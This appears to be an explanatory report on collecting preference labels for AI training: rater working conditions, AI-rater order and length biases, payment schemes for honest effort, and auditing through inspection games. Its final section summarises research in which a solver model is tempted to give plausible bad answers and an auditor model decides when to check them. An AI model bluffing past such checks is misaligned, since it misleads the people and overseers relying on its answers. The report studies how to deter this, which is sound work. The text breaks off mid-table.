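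Expertise has a clearer effect when a judgement depends on knowledge or training. In conversations from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), some crowdworkers called a reply dismissive while others thought it validated the speaker's feelings, but no two experts split that way on the same conversations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that some pairs of answers, including some in mathematics and programming, are hard for anyone outside the field to rank. Neither study tested drug questions, but the ibuprofen pair is hard to judge for the same reason.

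### Time, training and the threat of removal

Good raters can still do poor work under bad conditions. Most of the measured evidence comes from related tasks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the late batches, mainly because of two annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches. This suggests people had begun to label without much thought, although three annotators are too few to show how common this is. The review *Counting on Consensus* (2026) cites studies in which strict time limits reduced performance and long sessions without breaks made answers more variable.

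*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project that paid internal annotators by the hour and external ones by the conversation. In 74% of the external conversations that internal annotators rejected, the system had already attached a comment indicating that the writer had not followed instructions. Paying by the conversation may have encouraged haste, but the groups differed in other ways, and the reviewers may have preferred their own work.

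Strain on raters could also create a systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that give immediate, unconditional reassurance. They acknowledge that nobody has shown this directly in preference data. In one illustration, 20% of judgements come from raters under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. This shifts the overall preference by 3 percentage points (0.20 × 0.15). They expect the effect mainly in conversations about distress or loss, so it would affect the labels for a frightened patient's question more than those for a question about a sore knee.

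Workers describe conditions that could cause such problems. A Google rater told the Guardian that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, according to a passage reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task said it was often too short to work accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

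Others describe unpaid preparation and sudden dismissal. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe writes that a friend completed two hours of unpaid onboarding before doing mathematics tasks on Outlier. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of his assignments were reviews at $25. Outlier later deactivated his account and declined to give details of the violation. A communications specialist told Bianet that her colleagues on another platform feared one badly rated task would end their contracts, and that team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines.

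These conditions might affect the labels. Raters who cannot ask what a rule means have to guess, and raters who fear removal have a reason to choose what they think the reviewer wants. Dismissing experienced people also means losing their knowledge of the standard. None of these accounts measures how many labels change as a result. They may also be one-sided, since the union campaigns for better conditions and workers with grievances may be more willing to talk to reporters.

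Platforms have the opposite interest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) repeats its suppliers' assurances that Scale AI's pay is fair and competitive and that Translated's annotators can appeal against bad ratings. The paper reports no test of either claim. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over allegations that included unpaid waiting time. A designer who hires through a vendor can get better evidence by asking for records of how long annotators spend on each task, how many appeals they win and how long they stay.

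### AI raters

AI raters do not need breaks, but how far they agree with experts depends on the task. They do well when given explicit criteria, as on HealthBench. Jha gave three AI raters a much looser task, judging which of two answers was better overall, with ties allowed. Even when the order of the answers did not change a rater's verdict, that verdict matched the expert majority only 43% to 47% of the time.

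All three AI models agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from training data but has not tested this. Noisier expert labels could produce a similar gap. Either way, a developer that buys AI judgements to replace crowdworkers should not assume that it is getting an expert's opinion.

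The order of the answers was a larger problem. When Jha swapped them, the AI raters reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When only the format for reporting verdicts changed, one rater gave the same verdict on just 47% of items. Presenting every pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts corrects much of the order problem. This doubles the cost, which is still tiny. The designer also has to settle on an output format before measuring the AI rater's accuracy.

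Swapping the order of the answers does not remove all of an AI rater's biases. Earlier research that Jha cites documents a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the MT-Bench chatbot test in 2023, also looked for signs that models favour their own answers but had too little data to settle the question. A sensible precaution is to use an AI rater from a different family than the model in training, and to compare its choices with experts' choices on pairs where the worse answer is longer.

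A reward model's scores can also depend on the user's demographics. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model scored the same answer twice, with only the demographic details in the prompt changed. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt indicated a white or male user. A constant bonus like this does no harm in training that compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to each version of the prompt, which does teach a model to answer different groups differently. Some tailoring is right in medicine, for example in pregnancy, so someone with clinical knowledge has to separate the useful differences from the stereotypes.

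### Raters for the health answers

For the 10,000 health comparisons, the developer should hire pharmacists for the questions about medicines and lay contract workers for the rest. Hiring more lay workers would not correct the judgements on pairs with the persuasive flaw, and one judgement from a pharmacist, at $10, costs no more than five from lay workers.

Suppose 3,000 of the questions mention a medicine, and all 1,000 pairs with the persuasive flaw come from those questions. One pharmacist judges each pair whose question mentions a medicine, and three lay raters judge each of the other pairs.

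| Plan | Cost | Labels right, pairs with the flaw | Labels right, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lay raters on everything | $60,000 | 10.4% | 77.0% |
| Five lay raters on everything | $100,000 | 5.8% | 81.3% |
| One pharmacist on everything | $100,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Pharmacists on medicines, three lay raters on the rest | $72,000 | 90% | 86.1% |

The calculation assumes that a pharmacist is right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair, which the developer should test. If the true figure is 82%, the mixed plan still gets 83.7% of all labels right. The calculation also assumes that the questions are sorted well. If 200 of the flawed pairs go to lay raters because the user never named a drug, nearly all of those 200 labels will be wrong, and overall accuracy will fall to 84.6%. An AI rater using a pharmacist's rubric could check the other 7,000 pairs for such cases for less than $140,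 even when shown each pair in both orders.

The pharmacists need paid time to look up interactions. At $10 a judgement, a pharmacist who spends 15 minutes on each would earn $40 an hour, less than Project Lily reportedly pays for work that does not require a pharmacist. The developer should not use votes from its own users to label these pairs, because users would choose the reassuring answer too often. Patients can help judge tone, since pharmacists may favour a stiff, cautious answer out of professional habit. A few hundred patients could compare answers that pharmacists have already judged equally safe.

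## Paying raters for effort and honesty

A pharmacist paid $10 per judgement earns the same whether they check a drug interaction or pick an answer at random, and the developer usually cannot tell which the pharmacist did. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the developer) pays an agent (the rater) for work whose quality depends on effort only the agent can observe. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that companies currently rely on an honour code or on laborious expert checks.

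Preference data makes it harder to judge a rater's work. Two careful people can prefer different answers, so an unusual label doesn't prove that a rater was careless. The developer also can't judge one rater by the quality of the trained model, because training combines labels from many people and AI raters.

### A model of effort

Liu, Cai and colleagues represent effort by a number θ between 0 and 1. In one version of their model, θ is the chance that a rater judges a given pair carefully rather than flipping a coin. If a careful rater would pick answer B 75% of the time, a rater at θ = 0.5 picks it 62.5% of the time, halfway between 75% and 50%. In another version, θ multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With the earlier gap of 1.1, a rater at θ = 0.5 picks B about 63% of the time. Low effort produces random error in both versions.

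The developer mixes golden questions into the work and uses the answers to estimate θ. Every rater receives base pay, and those whose estimate passes a test also receive a bonus. The contract has to satisfy two constraints:

- **Participation:** the value of the expected pay, minus the cost of the effort, must be at least what the rater could get by turning the job down.
- **Incentive:** the effort that the developer wants must leave the rater at least as well off as any other level of effort.

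A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if a rater does best by working carefully and reporting truthfully. With golden questions, whose correct answers are already known, an incentive to work carefully is also an incentive to report truthfully, because a rater who works out the right answer has no reason to report a different one.

### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose each batch of work contains 20 golden questions, and a rater needs 15 correct answers to earn the bonus. A careful rater has a 90% chance of getting each one right, compared with 75% on ordinary pairs, because golden questions have clearer answers. That rater earns the bonus 98.9% of the time, and someone who guesses earns it 2.1% of the time. If the rater values the extra time and effort of being careful at $30 a batch, the bonus must exceed $30 / (0.989 − 0.021), or about $31, to make care worthwhile.

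That is enough to make care better than guessing, but a rater can also be careful on some pairs and guess on the rest. Suppose the cost of care falls in proportion to the number of pairs guessed. With a $31 bonus, taking care over every pair leaves the rater 65 cents ahead on average, after the cost of effort. Taking care over seven pairs in eight leaves the rater $2.66 ahead, so the rater will guess on some pairs. The developer can prevent this by raising the bonus or the pass mark.

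| Pass mark | Careful rater passes | Careful on 7 pairs in 8 passes | Guesser passes | Bonus needed for care to beat guessing | Bonus needed for full care to be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 98.9% | 93.3% | 2.1% | $31 | $141 |
| 16 of 20 | 95.7% | 83.0% | 0.6% | $32 | $47 |
| 17 of 20 | 86.7% | 64.8% | 0.1% | $35 | $35 |

If the test is lenient, the bonus must be very large, because a little carelessness barely changes a rater's chance of passing. A strict test works with a small bonus, but 13% of careful raters fail it by bad luck and miss the bonus.

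The participation constraint then determines the base pay. If the rater could net $50 from other work, the expected pay has to be at least $80 to cover that $50 and the $30 cost of care. At a pass mark of 16, a careful rater expects about $45 from the $47 bonus, so the base must be at least $35. At a pass mark of 15, the expected bonus is $139, so the developer overpays by $59 even with no base pay.

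Dismissing raters who fail is also an incentive, because they lose their future earnings, but it is harsh when the test is noisy. Even at the lenient pass mark of 15, a careful rater who completes 20 batches has about a 20% chance of failing at least once, so a platform that deactivates accounts after one failure will lose many good raters. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) also warns that incentives for effort may disadvantage people who have little time, few resources or less familiarity with the task.

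### Why more golden questions help slowly

If raters' effort were fixed, the chance that a careful rater fails by bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions. But raters can adjust their effort to the pass mark. Suppose the developer uses 2,000 golden questions and sets the pass mark at 75%. A careful rater who gets 90% right is almost certain to pass, but so is one who guesses on more than a quarter of the pairs and gets 79% right. To keep accuracy at 90%, the developer has to raise the pass mark towards 90%, where careful raters sometimes fail by chance.

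Liu, Cai and colleagues work out how fast the problem shrinks. In their simplest case, each golden question yields a score equal to θ plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and the rater passes if the average of *n* scores reaches a pass mark τ. A small increase in effort raises the expected bonus at the rate

W × √(n/2π) × e^(−n(θ − τ)²/2)

where *W* is the bonus. The rater stops adding effort when this equals the cost of adding a little more. For large *n*, that happens at a distance of roughly √(log n / n) above the pass mark. The chance of failing at that distance is proportional to 1/√(n log n).

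The developer's loss, compared with an ideal contract in which it could observe effort directly, shrinks at the same rate. If the formula held exactly, going from 20 golden questions to 80 would reduce the loss by about 59%. The loss arises because raters dislike risk and want extra pay for the chance of losing a bonus unfairly. If they cared only about their average pay, one golden question would be enough in this model. The dollar figures above ignore this dislike of risk, so a real contract would cost somewhat more.

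Paying in proportion to performance reduces the risk. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss then shrinks as 1/n, and that no contract can make it shrink faster. In the example, care raises the expected number of correct golden answers from 10 to 18, so any payment above $3.75 per correct answer makes full care worthwhile for the rater. At $3.75, a careful rater's pay has a standard deviation of about $5 a batch, compared with $12 under the $35 bonus with a pass mark of 17.

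The drawback is that the developer has less control over how much effort each rater chooses, whereas a pass mark keeps effort close to a known level. The loss from pass-or-fail bonuses shrinks slowly only if raters can cut their effort by tiny amounts. If they can choose only among a few fixed levels, such as reading everything or nothing, the loss shrinks exponentially. The slow rate seems more realistic, because real raters can skim one more paragraph or skip one more search.

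### Choosing the golden questions

Under the model, golden questions should have highly certain answers, because a wrong answer to a question on which people split evenly is almost no evidence about effort. They should also look like the rest of the work, or raters will put effort into only those questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since raters can exploit a small set.

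To find candidates cheaply, they use a reward model and pick the pairs on which its predicted probability is closest to 0 or 1. Among the 10% of pairs on which the model was most confident, its choice matched the existing label more than 90% of the time on most of six preference datasets. They suggest that human experts then check the candidates. This check is essential for health questions, because a reward model trained on lay judgements could be very confident that the reassuring ibuprofen answer is better, and a golden question built on that mistake would penalise the raters who got it right.

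They tested the two criteria on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each of 90 people read nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions were ordinary-looking pairs with very certain answers. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular answer, as in the attention checks common in surveys.

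| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | Accuracy, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, as the second criterion predicts, but the evidence is weak. One pair out of seven is 14 percentage points, so the difference between the two gaps is less than a third of a pair per person. Someone guessing would also pass a two-question test a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that the better questions may have encouraged more careful work, but everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so testing whether it improved anyone's work would require a comparison group without one.

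Developers who collect votes from their own users can't easily insert golden questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a substitute. The developer shows a user answers from two models, one known to be better, and treats a preference for the better model's answer as a sign that the user is reliable. The developer can then filter users or weight their votes. A single vote is weak evidence, because the weaker model will sometimes give the better answer. The method would also mislead if the weaker model were more flattering.

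### Paying raters to agree

When nobody knows the right answers, the developer can't use golden questions but can still compare a rater's answers with each other or with those of other raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking a rater's self-consistency, and find that in some conditions this requires checking fewer items than comparing the rater with an expert. As with AI raters, showing the same pair of answers again in the opposite order would expose someone who always picks the first answer, but not someone who always picks the longer one.

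The simplest way to compare raters is output agreement, which rewards them for giving similar answers. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives the example of asking people for a restaurant's average or median rating and rewarding them according to how close their reports are to each other. A developer could show two raters the same pair of AI answers and pay each rater $1 if they choose the same one.

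If both raters are careful and each picks the better answer 75% of the time, they agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A rater who guesses agrees with a careful partner only 50% of the time, so if each agreement pays $1, a careful rater earns an average of 12.5 cents more per pair. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) gives the condition for honesty when there are two possible opinions: people who hold either one must think others probably share it.

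A specialist among lay raters will often fail that condition. Suppose a pharmacist sees the danger in the reassuring ibuprofen answer but expects a lay partner to choose that answer 80% of the time. The pharmacist earns 20 cents on average by choosing honestly and 80 cents by choosing the reassuring answer.

Output agreement also rewards people for not reading at all. If every rater always answers "the first one", they agree on every pair and each earns the full $1, whereas raters who all read carefully would average 62.5 cents. If the order of the answers is randomised, a lone rater who reads carefully and reports honestly would match the others only half the time. Everyone answering "the first one" is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing strategy alone.

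### Rewarding good predictions

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, removes the penalty for an honest minority opinion. The developer uses one rater's report to predict what another rater will say, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is.

Suppose raters mark single health answers as safe or unsafe, and 20% of their marks are "unsafe". When one rater thinks an answer is unsafe, a second rater agrees 40% of the time. When the first rater thinks it is safe, the second calls it unsafe 15% of the time. Output agreement would encourage a rater who spots a danger to hide it, because the other rater will probably say "safe". Peer prediction works as follows:

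1. The first rater reports "unsafe" or "safe".
2. The developer turns this into a prediction about the second rater: a 40% chance of "unsafe" after the first report, or 15% after the second.
3. The second rater reports, and the developer counts "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0.
4. The first rater earns $1 minus the square of the difference between that number and the prediction.

A rater who spots a danger expects to earn 76 cents for reporting it and just under 70 cents for hiding it. A rater who sees no danger expects about 87 cents for an honest report and 81 cents for a false alarm. Honesty therefore pays more in both cases, provided the second rater is honest too.

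The scheme depends on the developer knowing those percentages and on all raters believing them. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) consider this the main obstacle to using it. The inventors suggested estimating the figures from past ratings, but past raters may not have been honest unless they already had an effective incentive to be.

One person's opinion must also carry some information about the other's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers tools for economic research with language models, describes a payment design for honest grading that did not meet this condition. It compared a grade with a quantity constructed to be independent of what the grader had seen, so honesty could not affect the payment. The system's own reviewer rejected the design.

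Lazy equilibria also remain. If every rater says "safe" without reading, each earns nearly 98 cents an answer, compared with an average of 85 cents when everyone is honest. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that the untruthful equilibria of the original method often pay more than the truthful one.

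### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the developer to know the percentages in advance. Each person gives an answer, predicts how many others will give each answer, and receives a payment with two parts.

One part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 70% of a large group choose the reassuring ibuprofen answer A and 30% choose B, but the average prediction was 85% for A and 15% for B. (Prelec uses a geometric average.) An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. People who chose B score ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and people who chose A score ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The other part rewards accurate predictions. Someone who predicted 70% and 30% scores 0, while someone who predicted 90% and 10% scores about −0.15.

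Raters can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes B is better expects B to be more popular than the group predicts, and so expects a good score for reporting it. B doesn't have to be the majority view, so the minority who noticed the drug interaction can earn more than everyone else. If everyone answers "the first one" and predicts that everyone else will too, the prediction is exactly right and both parts of the score are zero.

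The method assumes that people start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and update them in the same way. Prelec's version also needs a large group, whereas a developer may have only three raters per pair. Witkowski and Parkes later developed a version for small groups. Every rater still has to make a prediction as well as a judgement, which adds time and cost.

*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of how people judge the fairness of algorithms, used a simplified truth serum to encourage careful answers to some subjective multiple-choice questions. The top 10% of scorers received a $5 "honesty bonus". The study was not designed to test whether the serum worked. Paying only the top scorers may weaken the incentive to be honest, because a risky answer can give a participant a better chance of the bonus than an honest answer that scores higher on average.

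### Making lazy agreement unprofitable

Dasgupta and Ghosh showed in 2013 how to remove the reward for always answering "the first one" without asking raters for predictions. Two raters each judge several pairs. The developer pays them when they agree on the same pair but deducts money when one rater's answer on one pair matches the other's answer on a different pair. If both always say "the first one", the payment and the deduction cancel. Careful raters who are right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of shared pairs and match on 50% of different pairs. With a payment and deduction of $1 each, careful raters earn an average of 12.5 cents, while guessers average zero.

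This method assumes that all tasks look alike in advance. That is roughly true when each pair of answers responds to a different question and the order is random. The assumption fails when several comparisons involve the same answers, because a rater who prefers B to C and C to A will probably prefer B to A. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this connection in *Carrot and Stick*.

Suppose the assistant also writes answer C to the ibuprofen question, which just tells the user to ask a doctor. Rater 1 compares B with A, rater 2 compares C with A, and rater 3 compares C with B. Record each report as +1 if the rater prefers the first answer named and −1 otherwise. Rater 1's payment is

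(report 1 × report 2) − (report 1 × report 3)

If rater 1 prefers B to A, B is probably a strong answer and A a weak one. Rater 1 should therefore expect C to do better against A than against B. If rater 1 thinks C has a 60% chance of beating A and a 40% chance of beating B, reporting B earns 0.4 points on average and reporting A loses 0.4. When all three raters say "the first one", every report counts as +1, so the payment is 1 − 1 = 0.

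Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this rule. They also prove that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think, which pays the same. The proof assumes that raters have the same beliefs about how quality varies. It also assumes that preferences are strongly consistent, meaning that if most people prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, an even larger majority prefers B to A. Their general method for adding the necessary comparisons can make the dataset up to six times as large.

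They tried the rule on existing data about sushi preferences and Last.fm music listening. Neither dataset perfectly fitted the rule's assumptions, but the rule still gave a stronger incentive for truthful reports than for false ones. Nobody in those datasets was working for the payments, so the test does not show how raters would behave if they were.

Raters could defeat both rules by all relying on a visible but irrelevant feature, such as length. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, raters who always pick the longer answer agree on every shared pair and match on half of the different pairs, so they earn 50 cents, four times what the careful raters earn. They don't need to talk to one another, because length is easy to notice. The proofs don't cover this strategy because they assume that raters respond only to their judgement of quality. A developer can make it unprofitable by having a trusted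 expert judge a small random sample and paying raters for agreeing with the expert, but this again requires known answers.

In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, proposed a framework for pairwise feedback that treats effort and truthfulness together. They call it Acyclic Peer Agreement and set out three properties that such a mechanism should have:

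- *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility*, which by its name should prevent raters from settling on a strategy that ignores the answers, such as always choosing the first one.
- *ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, a version of the familiar requirement that honesty be a rater's best choice when the others are honest.
- *Effort Competitiveness*, which concerns whether the payments make it worthwhile to put in effort.

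This is a proposal for now. Manyika and colleagues say only that they hope to prove that their framework can satisfy all three.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids payments altogether, which it says are often impractical in real applications. Instead, it changes how training uses the feedback so that raters have less reason to misreport in order to steer the model.

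### Paying for an honest mistake

All these schemes are designed to elicit a careful, honest report of what a rater believes. On the health pairs with the persuasive flaw, a careful lay rater believes the wrong answer 80% of the time. Two such raters agree on 68% of those pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 62.5% of the ordinary ones. Output agreement therefore pays them more for the pairs they usually get wrong. Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction does not correct this, because it removes agreement that would occur across unrelated pairs, and these raters agree on the same pair for the same mistaken reason.

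Golden questions can work better if the developer knows where the mistakes are. Suppose 5 of the 20 golden questions have the same kind of flaw as the ibuprofen pair, and pharmacists have supplied the correct answers. A rater who reads carefully but never looks anything up gets 90% of the other 15 right but only 20% of these five, and so reaches the pass mark of 15 about 51% of the time. A rater who also checks interactions gets 90% right throughout and passes 98.9% of the time. If the rater values the extra effort of checking at $15 a batch, a bonus above about $32 makes it worthwhile.

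## Auditing raters, and auditing the auditors

Most labels used to train a model have no answer key, so auditors can't check them directly with golden questions. They can still compare raters with one another, re-judge a sample of their work, or look for signs that a rater didn't do the work.

### Agreement beyond chance

The cheapest check is to give two raters the same tasks and count how often they agree. The count can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters mark the same 100 health answers as safe or unsafe, and each marks 20 of them unsafe. They agree that 8 are unsafe and 68 are safe, so they agree 76% of the time. But two raters who each marked 20% of answers unsafe at random would agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²).

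Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

Chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Krippendorff's alpha instead divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1, which also gives about 0.25 here. It works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. On a seven-point scale, it can also treat a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7.

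Low agreement between raters could come from carelessness, a vague standard or a genuine difference of opinion, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers scored survey answers for signs of AI writing. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.718 on the overall likelihood that an AI had helped, but only 0.470 on how detailed an answer was, even though detail sounds like the more objective question.

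A high kappa doesn't show that raters are right, either. In the health example, lay raters usually get the pairs with the persuasive flaw wrong, yet their kappa is higher on those pairs (0.36, from 68% agreement against 50% expected by chance) than on ordinary pairs (0.25, from 62.5% against 50%).

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each rater's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Their example used anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients.

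A simple case shows why this is possible. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 75% and Cara 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The developer doesn't know these figures but can count agreements: Ana and Ben agree on 70% of pairs, Ana and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 55%. Define a rater's edge as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives an edge of 0. Twice the agreement rate between two raters, minus 1, then equals the product of their edges. The three products are 0.40, 0.16 and 0.10, and Ana's edge follows from them:

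Ana's edge² = (0.40 × 0.16) / 0.10 = 0.64

Her edge is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 90%. The full Dawid-Skene method copes with more raters and more than two labels. It also estimates separate error rates for each label, since a rater may miss many dangers but seldom raise a false alarm. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as the provisional answer to each task.
2. Score each rater against the provisional answers.
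3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who scored well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose Ana picks one answer while Ben and Cara pick the other. Ana's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 for her choice. Ben's accuracy gives 3 to 1 for theirs and Cara's gives 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 4.5 to 1. Dividing 9 by 4.5 gives odds of 2 to 1 for Ana's answer, so she is probably right.

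Multiplying odds like this is valid only if the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose two lay raters and a pharmacist judge all 10,000 health pairs. The lay raters are often fooled by the same persuasive flaw, so they agree with each other more than their accuracy warrants, and the method counts the extra agreement as skill. It estimates the lay raters' accuracy at 75.5% when it is 69.5%, and the pharmacist's at 80.5% when it is 90%. When both lay raters disagree with the pharmacist, they therefore outvote the pharmacist by odds of about 9.5 to 4.1. With the true accuracies, the pharmacist would win by 9 to 5.2.

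The result is worse on the 1,000 flawed pairs alone, where the agreement rates fit two explanations equally well. Either the lay raters are right 20% of the time and the pharmacist 90%, or the lay raters are right 80% of the time and the pharmacist 10%. The method starts from the majority vote, so it picks the second. Golden questions of the same kind would show which explanation is right.

### How many tasks to check

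An auditor can also re-judge a random sample of labels. If 5% of labels are faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no faulty label is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 labels this is 4.8%, so checking 59 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one fault. If 1% are faulty, the auditor needs to check 299 labels for the same chance.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 119 labels instead of 59. Even if the auditor misses nothing and all 59 labels pass, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 5%. Among 30,000 judgements, that could still mean up to about 1,500 bad ones.

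Sampling across the whole pool also reveals little about individual raters. Suppose 30 raters produce the 30,000 judgements. A sample of 59 includes about two from each rater. To get the same assurance about every rater, the auditor has to check 59 from each, or 1,770 in total, which costs $17,700 at the pharmacist's rate of $10 per check. It is cheaper to check a few judgements from each rater first, then check more from anyone whose work contains a fault.

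### The inspection game

Auditing also deters people from cutting corners. Suppose shirking on a task saves a rater $1 of effort but costs them $20 if they are caught, and auditors catch half the shirking in the tasks they check. If auditors check a share *a* of tasks, the expected loss from shirking is 0.5 × *a* × $20, or $10 × *a*. Shirking is therefore profitable on average if auditors check fewer than 10% of tasks.

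Auditors respond to incentives too, which turns the calculation into a game between them and the raters. Game theorists began studying such inspection games for arms control in the 1960s and have since applied them to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). Suppose checking a task costs the auditor $1 of effort, a check detects shirking half the time, and the auditor earns a $50 bonus for each case found. If raters shirk on a share *x* of tasks, a check earns 0.5 × *x* × $50 on average, so it is worth the effort only if *x* is above 4%.

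In the only equilibrium, auditors check 10% of tasks and raters shirk on 4%. If raters shirk on fewer than 4% of tasks, auditors do better by skipping checks. But once auditors check fewer than 10%, raters do better by shirking, and when shirking rises above 4%, auditors do better by checking again.

| Change | Tasks checked | Tasks shirked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% |
| Rater's penalty doubles to $40 | 5% | 4% |
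| Auditor's bonus doubles to $100 | 10% | 2% |
| Auditors catch all the shirking they check | 5% | 2% |

In the inspection game, doubling the penalty for shirking doesn't reduce shirking. Auditors check half as often instead, because the rate of shirking depends on the auditors' incentives. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, call this the model's central paradox and argue that it partly disappears in small populations. In their simulations, people copy peers who earn more, and a strategy can disappear permanently by chance. Severe penalties then reduce shirking, as do penalties barely above the gain from shirking, while moderate penalties work worst.

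When inspectors are very scarce, though, the size of the penalty again stops mattering. If violations start out rare, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so inspectors stop and violators take over. A developer with ten auditors and ten thousand contractors could end up in a similar position if it let auditors drop checks that seldom find anything. But the developer can order its auditors to keep checking, which no one can do with the inspectors in the model.

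*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and can commit to a random schedule. The other side then follows the rules as long as inspections remain. Suppose the developer can run one audit across five weekly batches, and a rater loses as much by being caught cheating as they gain by getting away with it. Von Stengel's formula gives each of the first four weeks a one in six chance of containing the audit, and the fifth a two in six chance. But a rater who sees the audit happen in week two knows there won't be another in the remaining three weeks. The developer can avoid this by drawing tasks at random throughout, without a fixed quota of audits, provided it pays auditors for carrying out the checks and not only for what they find.

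### When the rater and the auditor are both AI systems

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a pair of AI models. The solver answers a question, and the auditor decides whether to send the answer for a fuller check. An incentive here means a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards.

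The solver gets a reward *R* if nobody audits its answer or if the audit finds the answer good, and a lower reward *L* if the audit finds it bad. It also gains a temptation payoff Ω from a bad answer, which stands for the tendency of ordinary training to favour a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. The auditor gains *c* for a correct catch, loses *f* for a false alarm and pays *k* for each audit. In the mixed equilibrium,

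share of good answers = (c − k) / (c + f)

share of answers audited = Ω / (R − L)

With c = 50, k = 1, f = 0, Ω = 1 and R − L = 20, the solver gives good answers 98% of the time and the auditor checks 5%, as in the last row of the table above. If the auditor instead loses 10 for a false alarm, the share of good answers falls to 82%. Punishing auditors for false accusations makes them more reluctant to check, so checking becomes worthwhile only when bad answers are more common.

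The equilibrium in this model need not be stable, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed changing the rewards during training. They tested the idea on programming problems with two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then either accepted the program or wrote a single test meant to make it fail. The researchers ran the program against known tests to determine which model was right.

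They assigned a value to each outcome: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a bug the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug the auditor missed. After each round of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to more valuable outcomes.

| Training method | Incorrect programs, share of all attempts and abstentions |
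|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
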